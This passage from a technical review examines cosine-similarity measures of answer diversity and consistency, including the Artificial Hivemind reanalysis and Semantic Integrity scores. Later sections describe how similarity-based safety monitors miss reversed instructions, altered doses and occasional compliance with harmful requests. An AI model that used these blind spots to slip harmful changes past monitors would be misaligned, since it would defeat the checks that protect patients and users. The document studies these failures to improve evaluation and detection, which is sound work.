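- embeddings without one random direction, as a control.

They would then compute the AUROC of the mean cosine and the isotropy score for each version, and resample the questions to get a margin of error for each difference. If the baseline is about the same for all questions, centring should barely change the AUROC of the mean cosine. A set that mixes languages, or short and long answers, would show whether centring corrects an uneven baseline.

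The comparison could also test whitening with a covariance matrix computed only from differences between paraphrases. Ordinary whitening shrinks the directions in which texts vary most, whatever the reason. Because paraphrases share a meaning, this version would shrink the directions in which wording varies and leave more weight on differences in meaning.

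## The Artificial Hivemind dispute: what a cosine above 0.8 shows

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used cosines above 0.8 to argue that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and found that answers to the same prompt often have a cosine above 0.8 even when their ideas differ. A cosine that high therefore doesn't by itself show that two answers contain the same idea, even with an encoder like OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives answers to unrelated prompts a median cosine of only about 0.11.

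### The claim and its evidence

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them in their tests. Typical requests are for a motto, a short story or a tip for managing coworkers. Three people judged each of the 100, and a majority called 89 open-ended.

Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each prompt 50 times, and their main analysis covers 25 of them. For each model and prompt, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosines of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues named this pattern the Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could narrow human creativity over time.

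The cosine barely changed with how open-ended a prompt was. It averaged 0.800 for prompts that at least one judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Perhaps the models don't give more varied answers when a prompt allows them, or perhaps they do and the cosine doesn't reflect it.

Rewording the prompts also had little effect. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and 42 models answered every wording 20 times. The mean cosine was 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase. The first value estimates the squared length of a prompt's average embedding, and the second estimates the dot product of two such averages. If both wordings produce the same spread, their average embeddings have a cosine of about 0.781/0.821, or 0.95. But both sets of answers share a topic and format, so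 the test can't show whether they share ideas.

Another test used only the order of the cosines. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 answers most similar to one another from the 1,250 that 25 models gave to each prompt, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model's answers occupied a separate region of the embedding space. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Nobody has measured the count for 25 writers who think independently, so it's hard to say whether 8 is high.

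### A stricter comparison

To judge whether a cosine is high, a researcher needs a null distribution, which is the range of values and their frequencies when the effect is absent. Random pairs of answers to different prompts are a weak choice. One answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt would be more similar simply because they stayed on topic, whoever wrote them.

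Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked for pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and found such pairs in two ways:

- For 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings of the answers and paired answers from different clusters.
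- For 15 prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each one a core idea. They then paired answers with different ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 20% |

The clustering method may count some paraphrases as "different" pairs. Its main algorithm, HDBSCAN, gave a usable result for only 16 prompts. For the other 34, Schaeffer and colleagues used an algorithm that always finds five clusters, even if all the answers share one idea. Changing the number of clusters to three or eight barely changed the median, but this doesn't rule out the problem. The labelled pairs are better evidence because the labels come from the text alone, though a labeller that splits ideas too finely would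 also raise the cosines.

The typical cosine for different ideas also varied between prompts, from 0.33 to 0.81 in the labelled pairs. So a cosine of 0.75 would be unusually high for one prompt and below average for another.

Even within a prompt, cosine separated pairs with the same idea from pairs with different ideas only moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.727 over the 15 prompts.

### How much convergence remains

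Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some of the effect remains. They compare their results with a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, in which Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of response pairs still had a cosine above 0.8. This is 1.9 times the share for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different labelled ideas.

These ratios may compare different quantities. The min-p test used the same set-up as the main test, which counts prompts by their average cosine. If 61.2% is also a share of prompts, it should be compared with the share of prompts whose different-idea pairs have a typical cosine above 0.8. That share was 22% among the clustered prompts (11 of 50) and 7% among the labelled prompts (1 of 15). The remaining effect would then be a ratio of about three to nine, although the upper figure depends on a single prompt.

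Other differences have the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues compared answers from the same model, which share its typical wording, whereas most of the different-idea pairs probably come from two different models.

The different-idea pairs also exclude all agreement by design. If 50 people each wrote a metaphor about time, some of them would choose a river, and the similarity of their answers would exceed this baseline too. The comparison therefore shows how similar different ideas can look, but not how much agreement to expect from people.

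Answering that question requires human responses to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### One dominant metaphor

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues projected the embeddings onto their first two principal components and saw two clusters, a large one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver".

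Keeping only the first two principal components can leave out much of the structure. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors on twelve topics, with 50 answers per topic from each of 15 mostly newer models. The first two components explained 25% to 41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. In the original paper's metaphors about time, the first two explained only 18%.

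They then counted clusters without reducing the data to two dimensions. Below, "original metaphors" refers to 2,150 answers from the 43 shared models, and "matched sample" refers to subsets of 750 answers, the same number as in the new data.

| Method | New metaphors, range over topics | Original metaphors about time | Matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
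| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral clustering | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

The counts vary too much to establish how many ideas there are. Each von Mises–Fisher component is symmetric about its centre, so a single elongated cluster may need several components. On the matched sample, the other two methods found between one and three clusters, which is consistent with the original description. Some coarser settings also gave exactly two clusters on the full set of original metaphors.

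Labeling the metaphors gives a clearer answer. Claude Fable 5 labeled each answer with everything the answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The percentages sum to more than 100% because 132 answers contained several metaphors. In the original answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

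Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such shares by the effective number of metaphors, which is the exponential of the shares' entropy and equals 2 when two metaphors are equally common. It is 1.86 for the 617 new answers that each used only one metaphor, 85.1% of which used a river. The "two clusters" description was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more alike, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated.

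A separate instance of the same model relabelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. The main metaphor it identified was among the earlier labels for all 100 new answers and 96 of the original ones. This test doesn't replace a human check, but readers can easily verify whether a sentence mentions a river.

### Why variance and effective rank disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked whether time was a typical topic. Their main measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, is the same quantity as the trace score, 1 − R̄². Within models, time had the lowest value of the twelve topics, 0.144, which corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.854 between different answers.

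By effective rank, however, time was the second most diverse topic. Effective rank uses the eigenvalues of the centred embeddings' covariance matrix. It divides them by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiates it. The division removes the total spread, so effective rank measures only how evenly the embeddings spread across different directions. The semantic isotropy score also uses an entropy of eigenvalues, but it doesn't centre the embeddings first, so it still responds to the overall level of similarity.

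The invented sets of ten answers from earlier sections show the difference:

| Ten answers | Mean cosine | Variance (1 − R̄²) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps (0.95 within, 0.68 between) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Every pair at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 9.0 |
| Every pair at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 9.0 |

Ten near-identical answers have the same effective rank as ten much more varied ones, and a far higher rank than answers that fall into two distinct groups. Similarly, most metaphors about time are variations on the river, but their small differences in wording shift the embeddings in many directions.

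Variance follows the ideas better, but only roughly. Claude Fable 5 assigned one core idea to each of 100 answers per topic, in two separate samples. Results for five of the topics were:

| Topic | Variance over all models | Share with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.284 | 71.5% | 1.57 |
| Time | 0.301 | 68% | 1.63 |
| Hope | 0.322 | 24% | 4.42 |
| Travel | 0.351 | 42% | 2.95 |
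| Food | 0.431 | 24% | 4.33 |

Metaphors about hope have a lower variance than metaphors about travel, although the hope metaphors express more varied ideas. Across all twelve topics, the rank correlation between variance and the two label measures was 0.57 to 0.69.

The gap grew when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt to ask the models to write as a poet known for startling images who avoids clichés. Across all models, the variance rose from 0.341 to 0.443 and the effective rank from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase was not statistically significant.

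Much of the increase in effective rank could therefore reflect wording. But the labels cover only ideas shared by at least ten of the 100 answers, so they would not show a shift towards rare ideas. The share of answers that fitted none of these ideas did rise, from 20% to at least 39%. Among the answers that fitted one, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%.

### Changes to the original paper

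Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that more varied answers had to come from training, because min-p sampling had not solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure doesn't rule out all the others, and that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity. Rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity, although they didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

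A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious on these points. It describes two visually prominent regions in the plot, where the original described "just two primary clusters". It states that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", and it presents training as one part of a broader solution. It also acknowledges that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. The revision keeps the main figures and the conclusion that models converge. It doesn't cite the reanalysis, so it may not be a direct reply.

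### What a validated measure would need

Schaeffer and colleagues write that no measure of diversity has passed a proper test on this kind of open-ended prompt. They propose collecting human similarity ratings for many answers to each prompt, then checking which measures agree with the ratings. The candidates include cosine similarity, word overlap, ratings by language models, and the effective number of categories that people find. Researchers would also use the human ratings to set any threshold, which is now set by convention.

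Language models are imperfect substitutes for human raters because they tend to prefer text that resembles their own. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that asking a model to name the idea in an answer is safer than asking it to rate similarity, because a reader can check the label against the text.

They also cite a 2021 test by Tevet and Berant, in which cosine similarity from a sentence encoder was the best automatic measure of content diversity but did worse than human raters. It did worse still when the sets of answers had similar variety in wording, so part of its apparent sensitivity to content came from wording.

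### Comparing cosine with human ratings

In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues ran a small version of the proposed test. They selected 90 pairs of answers from the data released with *Artificial Hivemind*, covering a range of cosines, and edited some to change the form but keep the meaning. Three people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, then separately for meaning and form.

Cosines from Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. InfoMatch, which uses the same encoder but compares the answers sentence by sentence in both directions, reached 0.606. Two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L, reached 0.538 and 0.525. The encoder can therefore provide more information about meaning than one vector per answer retains.

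With only 90 pairs, these correlations are imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.57 for the whole-answer cosine's correlation. The pairs were edited to separate form from meaning, which also affects how well the results apply to ordinary answers.

The correlation between cosine and the ratings of form was 0.140, too low to distinguish from zero. Raters judged form by features such as lists, headings and length, which barely affect the embedding. In one pair with a cosine of 0.852, the answers differed in content, structure and length, and the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

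The rating scale may explain part of the gap. For overall similarity, a rating of 1 meant "as different as two answers to this question could be", so raters judged similarity relative to the prompt. Raw cosines aren't adjusted for the prompt, and the reanalysis found that the typical cosine for different ideas depends heavily on it. Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt might therefore bring cosines closer to the ratings, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

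### Similarity within and between models

Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 newer models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers per model and prompt. They converted each similarity to a distance by subtracting it from 1 and calculated

N = (random − between) / (random − within),

where "within" is the average distance between answers from the same model, "between" is the average for different models, and "random" is the average for pairs drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. The last column in the table covers 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year.

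| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N | Change in "between", 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 | +3.2% |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | +1.2% |

Whole-answer embeddings make the models look most alike, but their N of 0.905 depends on the random pairs, most of which answer different prompts. Suppose answers with different ideas have an average distance of 0.30 under this encoder, about the same as under OpenAI's. Using that instead of the random-pair distance would lower N to 0.62 for the same answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank measures, and also report the raw distances.

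The trends don't depend on N. Between 2024 and 2026, the models moved closer together by whole-answer cosine but further apart by sentence matching, even though both measures use the same encoder. This may be because newer models cover the same broad themes with different details. Length may also contribute, because the models' typical answer lengths came to differ more, and a longer answer has more sentences without a match.

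The trend was clearer within models. Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of content and form, and 22 of them changed significantly within models. Each model's answers became more alike on 17 of those 22. Between models, 21 measures changed significantly, and the models became more different on 14 of them. The model families didn't keep the same model size from year to year, so the trends can't be attributed to any single cause.

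### Why correcting the encoder's baseline is not enough

Answers to one prompt have a second shared component, in addition to the one that all texts have in common. An embedding can be written as

uᵢ = √b · m + √p · t + √(1 − b − p) · vᵢ.

As before, m is the direction that all texts share and b is the baseline cosine. Answers to the same prompt also share a direction t, for example because they have a common topic, vocabulary and format. For each answer, m, t and the remainder vᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the remainders of answers with different ideas have an average cosine of 0, the answers themselves have an average cosine of b + p.

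With b = 0.11 and a cosine of 0.70 for different ideas, p is 0.59. Centring on general text removes m but leaves t. Rescaling the centred vectors to length 1 then gives a cosine of 0.59/0.89, or 0.66, for different ideas, and changes a cosine of 0.80 to 0.78. The two values are almost as close together as before.

Whitening may not solve this either, because it applies the same map to every text, while t changes from prompt to prompt. Removing t for all prompts could mean removing most of the directions the encoder uses to represent topics.

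A correction for each prompt would use b + p as the baseline in the earlier rescaling formula. With a baseline of 0.70, a cosine of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.70)/0.30, or 0.33. The typical cosines that Schaeffer and colleagues found with labelled ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. With the lowest of these as the baseline, 0.80 becomes 0.70, and with the highest it becomes −0.05.

The ten sampled answers can't supply this baseline, because their mean includes any idea they share. If nearly all of them mention a river, subtracting the mean also removes what the river contributes to their embeddings. A researcher could instead embed a separate set of answers written to differ in meaning but keep the same format. For the question about Australia's capital, these could be sentences naming Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and other cities, and the researcher would measure their average cosine.

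If this baseline varies as much for factual questions as it did for open-ended prompts, it also affects how questions rank by uncertainty. A model could give conflicting answers to a question with a high baseline and still appear more certain than on a question with a lower baseline where only its wording varied.

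## Consistency scores and changes of meaning that matter for safety

In June 2026, Lee and Park reported in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* that a structured prompt made models answer more consistently. Their main measure, Semantic Integrity, is the average cosine between repeated answers and their centroid. It rose for nearly every model, but it can rise even when a model's decisions become less stable. Other tests show that cosine similarity often changes more when text is reworded than when an instruction is reversed or a dose is changed.

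### The Semantic Integrity score

Write ū for the centroid, as before. For unit embeddings, the average of uᵢ · ū is R̄², and dividing by the centroid's length gives

Semantic Integrity = R̄² / R̄ = R̄.

Unrelated answers therefore score above 0. If the embeddings of K answers are at right angles to each other, the score is 1/√K, which is 0.32 for ten answers and 0.71 for two. A score of 0.95 from ten answers corresponds to a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.89.

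Lee and Park tested 26 models from four companies on eight Korean-language scenarios from student life, with ten answers per scenario. The scenarios called for decisions with no objectively correct answer, such as how to resolve an ethical conflict or divide scarce resources. In the structured prompt, they told the model to sort the information into facts, inferences and emotional signals before choosing an action.

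In the main group of 12 newer models, Semantic Integrity rose for every model, by an average of 0.021. This is roughly equivalent to a rise in mean cosine from 0.90 to 0.94. The effect size was 3.08, measured by Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. It can therefore be very large when the models' scores lie close together, as they did here.

The structured prompt also asked for answers in JSON, so every answer repeated the same field names. The gain remained after the field names were removed, with an effect of 2.88. For a prompt that asked for JSON without the sorting step, removing the field names reduced the effect from 1.88 to −0.20, so the shared formatting had produced the whole apparent gain.

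Lee and Park describe the score as a proxy for how closely answers cluster, not a measure of correct reasoning or good decisions. They warn that "convergence toward shared error remains possible". The effect also depended on the encoder, and it disappeared with a MiniLM encoder that gave nearly all the Korean answers very high cosines.

Decisions were measured separately, by feeding a model's first answer back to it and counting how often the chosen action changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Semantic Integrity of 0.972 but changed its action in 82% of comparisons. In another experiment, the JSON fields were for irrelevant details such as time, place and participants. Average Semantic Integrity rose from 0.952 to 0.962, while the share of changed decisions rose from 8% to 42%.

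Semantic Integrity compares answers to one prompt, while the flip rate compares answers across turns. Even with a perfect encoder, a model could therefore score high and still change its answer in a later turn. A test on 16 older models comes closer to a direct comparison. The facts and inferences that a model listed in its first and second turns had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, yet the action differed in 33% of comparisons. The encoder did not receive the action, so a score computed from a model's stated reasons can miss a change in its decision.

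### One compliance among nine refusals

An average can hide a rare but serious answer. Suppose a model receives a dangerous request ten times, refuses nine times and complies once. The cosine is 0.95 between any two refusals and 0.70 between the compliant answer and each refusal. There are 36 pairs of refusals and 9 mixed pairs, so the mean cosine is (36 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.70)/45 = 0.90.

A second model refuses all ten times but varies its wording more, so every pair has a cosine of 0.85. A third complies every time in nearly the same words.

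| Score | Nine refusals, one compliance | Ten reworded refusals | Ten compliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Semantic Integrity | 0.954 | 0.930 | 0.977 |
| Lowest pairwise cosine | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Discrete semantic entropy, grouped correctly | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of answers that comply | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The model that never complies is the least consistent of the three by both mean cosine and Semantic Integrity. The first model's mean cosine would fall below 0.85 only if its single compliant answer had a cosine under 0.45 with the refusals. That is unlikely, because answers to the same prompt often have cosines around 0.70 even when their ideas differ.

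The lowest pairwise cosine does identify the first model, because in this example the compliant response is further from the refusals than the refusals are from each other. This would hold for a real encoder only if a change of meaning moved the embedding further than a change of wording.

### Separating meaning from wording

Researchers have reported for years that encoders handle negation badly. In 2019, Blagec and colleagues compared biomedical sentences and found that pairs differing by a negation or an antonym had higher average cosine similarity than pairs with similar meanings, for every model they tested.

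Newer encoders make the same kind of error. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) takes a headline about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity and compares it with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Most of the encoders tested rated the negation as closer. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the same sentence with "not" inserted, but 0.96 to a harmless variant that differed by two words.

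These comparisons don't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of word overlap. A negation usually just adds a word to the original sentence, whereas a paraphrase replaces many words. An encoder that responded mainly to shared words would therefore place the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, even if it also represented the reversal in meaning.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effects of wording and decision. Each of 20 base sentences had four variants. Two kept the decision, one in similar wording and one in different wording, and the other two reversed it. Frias scored the resulting 80 pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders.

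When Frias compared closely worded reversals with freely worded agreements, as a naive test would, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 cases, meaning that every reversal had a higher cosine than every agreement. With word overlap held constant, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73. The two strongest encoders achieved AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 in separating reversals from paraphrases with equally high word overlap.

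Most of these encoders therefore detect a reversal to some extent, but a change of wording affects their cosines much more. The same cosines separated similar from different wording with an AUROC of at least 0.975. The test had only ten pairs in each condition, and one language model generated all the sentences.

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) controls for wording in another way, by inserting either a negation or a harmless term into the same sentence. Some encoders did not distinguish between the two insertions, and some were very sensitive to the position of the inserted word.

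A naive comparison, which doesn't control for word overlap, is often the realistic one for dispersion scores because nobody controls the overlap between a model's sampled answers. The risk of missing a change in meaning is greatest when a model reuses its phrasing and changes only the decisive word. Refusal and full compliance are probably easier to separate, because a compliant answer contains instructions that a refusal lacks.

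### A monitoring tool that raised no alarms

Frias also audited a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The system flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it, because their cosines were all between 0.832 and 0.9997. One rewrite, with a cosine of 0.9608, replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for patients who report chest tightness.

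A higher cut-off would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites had cosines in much the same range, from 0.869 to 0.993. Even a cut-off tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for separating harmful changes from faithful rewrites varied by type of change:

| Change to the instruction | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
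| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the changed instructions were usually closer to the original than the faithful rewrites were. By this measure, weakened obligations and altered quantities are harder to detect than negation, which has received most of the attention. The encoder in this system was also one of the weakest in the controlled test, scoring 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks. But the tool did no better than chance even with one of the strongest encoders, scoring 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the separately written set.

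### Doses, numbers and units

Quantities make a good test because the true distance between them is known. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" to see whether closer quantities had higher cosine similarities. The phrases covered length, mass, volume and time, on scales from 0–10 up to 100,000.

The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.36, and the best encoder reached 0.50. An average of 0.36 means that the encoders correctly identified which of two quantities was closer to a third 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder that Lee and Park used for Semantic Integrity came second to last, at 63%. Newer and larger encoders had no clear advantage.

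Much of the error comes from how the numbers are written. Two widely used encoders gave 2.5 a higher similarity to 7.5 than to 3, whichever unit followed, probably because 2.5 and 7.5 both have a decimal point and end in 5. Equal quantities in different units, such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters", can also look different, since none of the unit conversions had cosines that stayed close to 1. A model could therefore look inconsistent when it gives the same dose in grams and then in milligrams, but stable when it changes 2.5 to 7.5.

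Opitz and Michail then trained a linear model to predict distances from the differences in each coordinate. The model could have recovered the quantity if the encoder stored it in a few coordinates that cosine similarity underweights. On new pairs, the average correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Whitening also reweights the embedding space but uses no information about quantities, so it is unlikely to solve this problem.

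These phrases contain little besides the number and its unit. In a full paragraph of medical advice, the dose is a much smaller part of the text, so changing it would probably move the embedding even less.

### How small edits compare with a translation

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested four kinds of edit on a much larger scale. They converted each English sentence into a graph of its meaning, changed one element, and turned the graph back into text. The edits negated a statement, swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced a word with a more general term. They then used an entailment model to remove edits that left the meaning too close to the original.

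Each test checked whether the encoder placed a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the edited version. Guessing would be right half the time. On sentences in 200 languages, the best encoder was right 90.5% of the time, and the encoder used in Semantic Integrity was right 75% of the time. Negation was the easiest edit to detect on average.

These results look much better than those of the monitoring tool, but the tasks differ. Here, the original and the edited sentence have similar wording and are compared with the same translation, so the encoder only has to place the translation slightly closer to the original. A dispersion score adds up all differences between outputs, so harmless changes of phrasing can hide a small difference in meaning.

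The task is harder for longer texts. On one of the three collections, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although each edit changed only one sentence. Many safety-relevant answers are at least a paragraph long, and one sentence can reverse their advice.

### Training encoders to notice the difference

Some researchers try to correct the encoder itself. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes an encoder on sets of three sentences written by a language model, so it learns to separate statements that differ by a negation or a hedge such as "may". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* adds a component to an existing encoder for the same purpose. Neither approach mainly targets changed quantities, which were among the hardest cases for the monitoring tool.

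Encoders that accept instructions can also be prompted. Michail and colleagues prompted several encoders to represent every detail of the text. With this instruction, the multilingual E5 model did best on two of the three collections, while the smallest Qwen3 encoder came last on average. The instruction alone is evidently not enough, and measuring its effect would require testing each encoder with and without it.

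Labelled examples can also reveal which direction in the embedding space matters. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) compares two ways of separating safe from unsafe answers. One uses closeness to a prototype of a safe answer. The other uses a direction fitted to the difference between the average safe and average unsafe answers. After the removal of answers that opened with a standard refusal, the AUROCs were:

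| Collection of answers | Closeness to the safe prototype | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.50–0.54 | 0.58–0.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.46–0.51 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Aegis | 0.36–0.39 | 0.76–0.80 |

The embeddings contain some information about safety, but distance from a typical safe answer doesn't reveal it. Semantic Integrity also relies on closeness to an average, and it has no labelled examples to show which differences matter. The comparison leaves out standard refusals, so it doesn't measure how far a refusal is from a compliant answer.

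### The same wrong answer every time

No measure of disagreement can detect an error that a model repeats in every response, even with a better encoder. In the invented example, the model that complies with the dangerous request all ten times has the highest Semantic Integrity and a semantic entropy of 0.

The medical-image test by Fazla and colleagues shows that this can be common. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, answered 37.2% of the questions correctly. The agreement among its ten answers to each question overstated its accuracy by an average of 59.4 percentage points. If the overstatement occurred at every level of agreement, the model gave its most frequent option about 97% of the time. Even if all its correct answers were unanimous, agreement on the wrong ones would have averaged about 95%.

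Agreement was therefore barely better than chance at finding this model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.508, and the Radial Dispersion Score was similar at 0.516. Other models varied their answers more when they were wrong. For Qwen2-VL-7B, both scores had an AUROC of about 0.64.

The definition of an error also matters. In one of the datasets used by Agnimo and colleagues, a statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied document doesn't support it, even when it is true. A model may add a true but unsupported fact from its training data to every answer, with no sign of uncertainty. This may help explain why the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak in their tests.

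### Checking answers against a document

A system can look for repeated errors by comparing each answer with outside evidence. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested this on retrieval systems, which give a model documents to answer from. Sinha set each threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then measured how many faithful answers that threshold also flagged.

With artificial errors, made by swapping in answers to other questions, the method raised no false alarms. With errors that ChatGPT had written, from a collection called HaluEval, it flagged every faithful answer. The results for different tools on that collection were:

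| Tool | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, bge-base-en-v1.5 | 94.3% | 100% |
| Cosine, text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pair of entailment models | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

A tool that flagged answers at random would flag the same share of faithful and hallucinated ones, so the cosines did no better than chance. The strict target doesn't fully explain this, because the embedding-based method still flagged about 78% of faithful answers when Sinha relaxed the threshold to match the judge's 67%.

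The false alarm rate varied with the kind of error. It was 88% on answers from a mix of models and 50% on GPT-3 biographies, which often contained entirely made-up facts. Errors that stay close to the document's subject and style are harder to detect. Testing on artificial errors can therefore make a detector look much better than it is in real use.

### Entailment models, behaviour labels and judges

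In Sinha's test, a single entailment model did no better than cosines and flagged every faithful answer. The pair of models did better but still flagged more than half of the faithful answers. An entailment model that works on one team's examples may also fail on another's. The one Frias tried on the rewritten instructions had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set but 0.533 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71) on the separately written set.

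For safety, it may be simpler to label what each answer does. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each request, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A language-model judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. The stability score for a request is the share of its answers with the most common label.

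Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was much less stable on requests for copyrighted text (average score 0.57) than on requests about self-harm (0.99). In the invented example, the model that complies once would score 0.9 and the model that always refuses would score 1, so the score correctly ranks the second model higher. The model that always complies would also score 1, so Larsen reports compliance rates as well.

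The simplest way to label refusals is to look for standard opening phrases such as "I cannot", but this mislabels refusals that open differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines the refusals that such a detector missed. Of these, 37% opened by deflecting the request, 26% opened by pushing back on it, and 25% were explicit refusals in words outside the list, such as "No, I cannot". Others began as if the model would comply and declined later. Such a detector could report a change of behaviour when the model had only changed its opening words.

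Language-model judges handle varied wording better, but they also disagree with each other. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of answers. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the same Llama answers, the share of requests with inconsistent behaviour was 32% under one judge and 27% under the other. The judge alone caused some of the measured inconsistency, including at least 9 of the 81 cases for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

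Small error rates matter when the goal is to find one unusual answer among many. If a judge mistook 2% of refusals for compliance, independently each time, it would have an 18% chance of mislabeling at least one of ten genuine refusals. Having a person or a second judge check only the minority labels would remove most of these false alarms with little extra work.

Judges can miss errors too. GPT-4o-mini missed a third of the hallucinations in Sinha's test. It is an old and small model by the standards of late 2026, so current judges may well do better.

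### Embeddings as a cheap first screen

Embeddings are still attractive when there are many prompts to check. Embedding ten answers takes ten passes through a small encoder, while comparing every pair with an entailment model takes 90 checks, because each of the 45 pairs is checked in both directions. Labelling the behaviour in each answer with a large judge takes only ten calls, so embeddings save less compute there, and the saving comes mainly from the encoder being smaller than the judge.

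An embedding screen also doesn't need a list of behaviours in advance, so it can flag answers in the wrong language, answers to a different question, and other unexpected answers that a judge with three labels might miss. Raveendran and colleagues make a related argument for grouping answers by their embeddings. Each group has a real answer at its centre, so a person can read one example per group and see why the score is high. However, a reversed instruction may be grouped with the answers it contradicts.

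High dispersion is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the check is still needed when dispersion is low. The medical-image test gives some support for using uncertainty this way, because Fazla and colleagues found that uncertainty on the original questions predicted which answers would change when the researchers altered the options.

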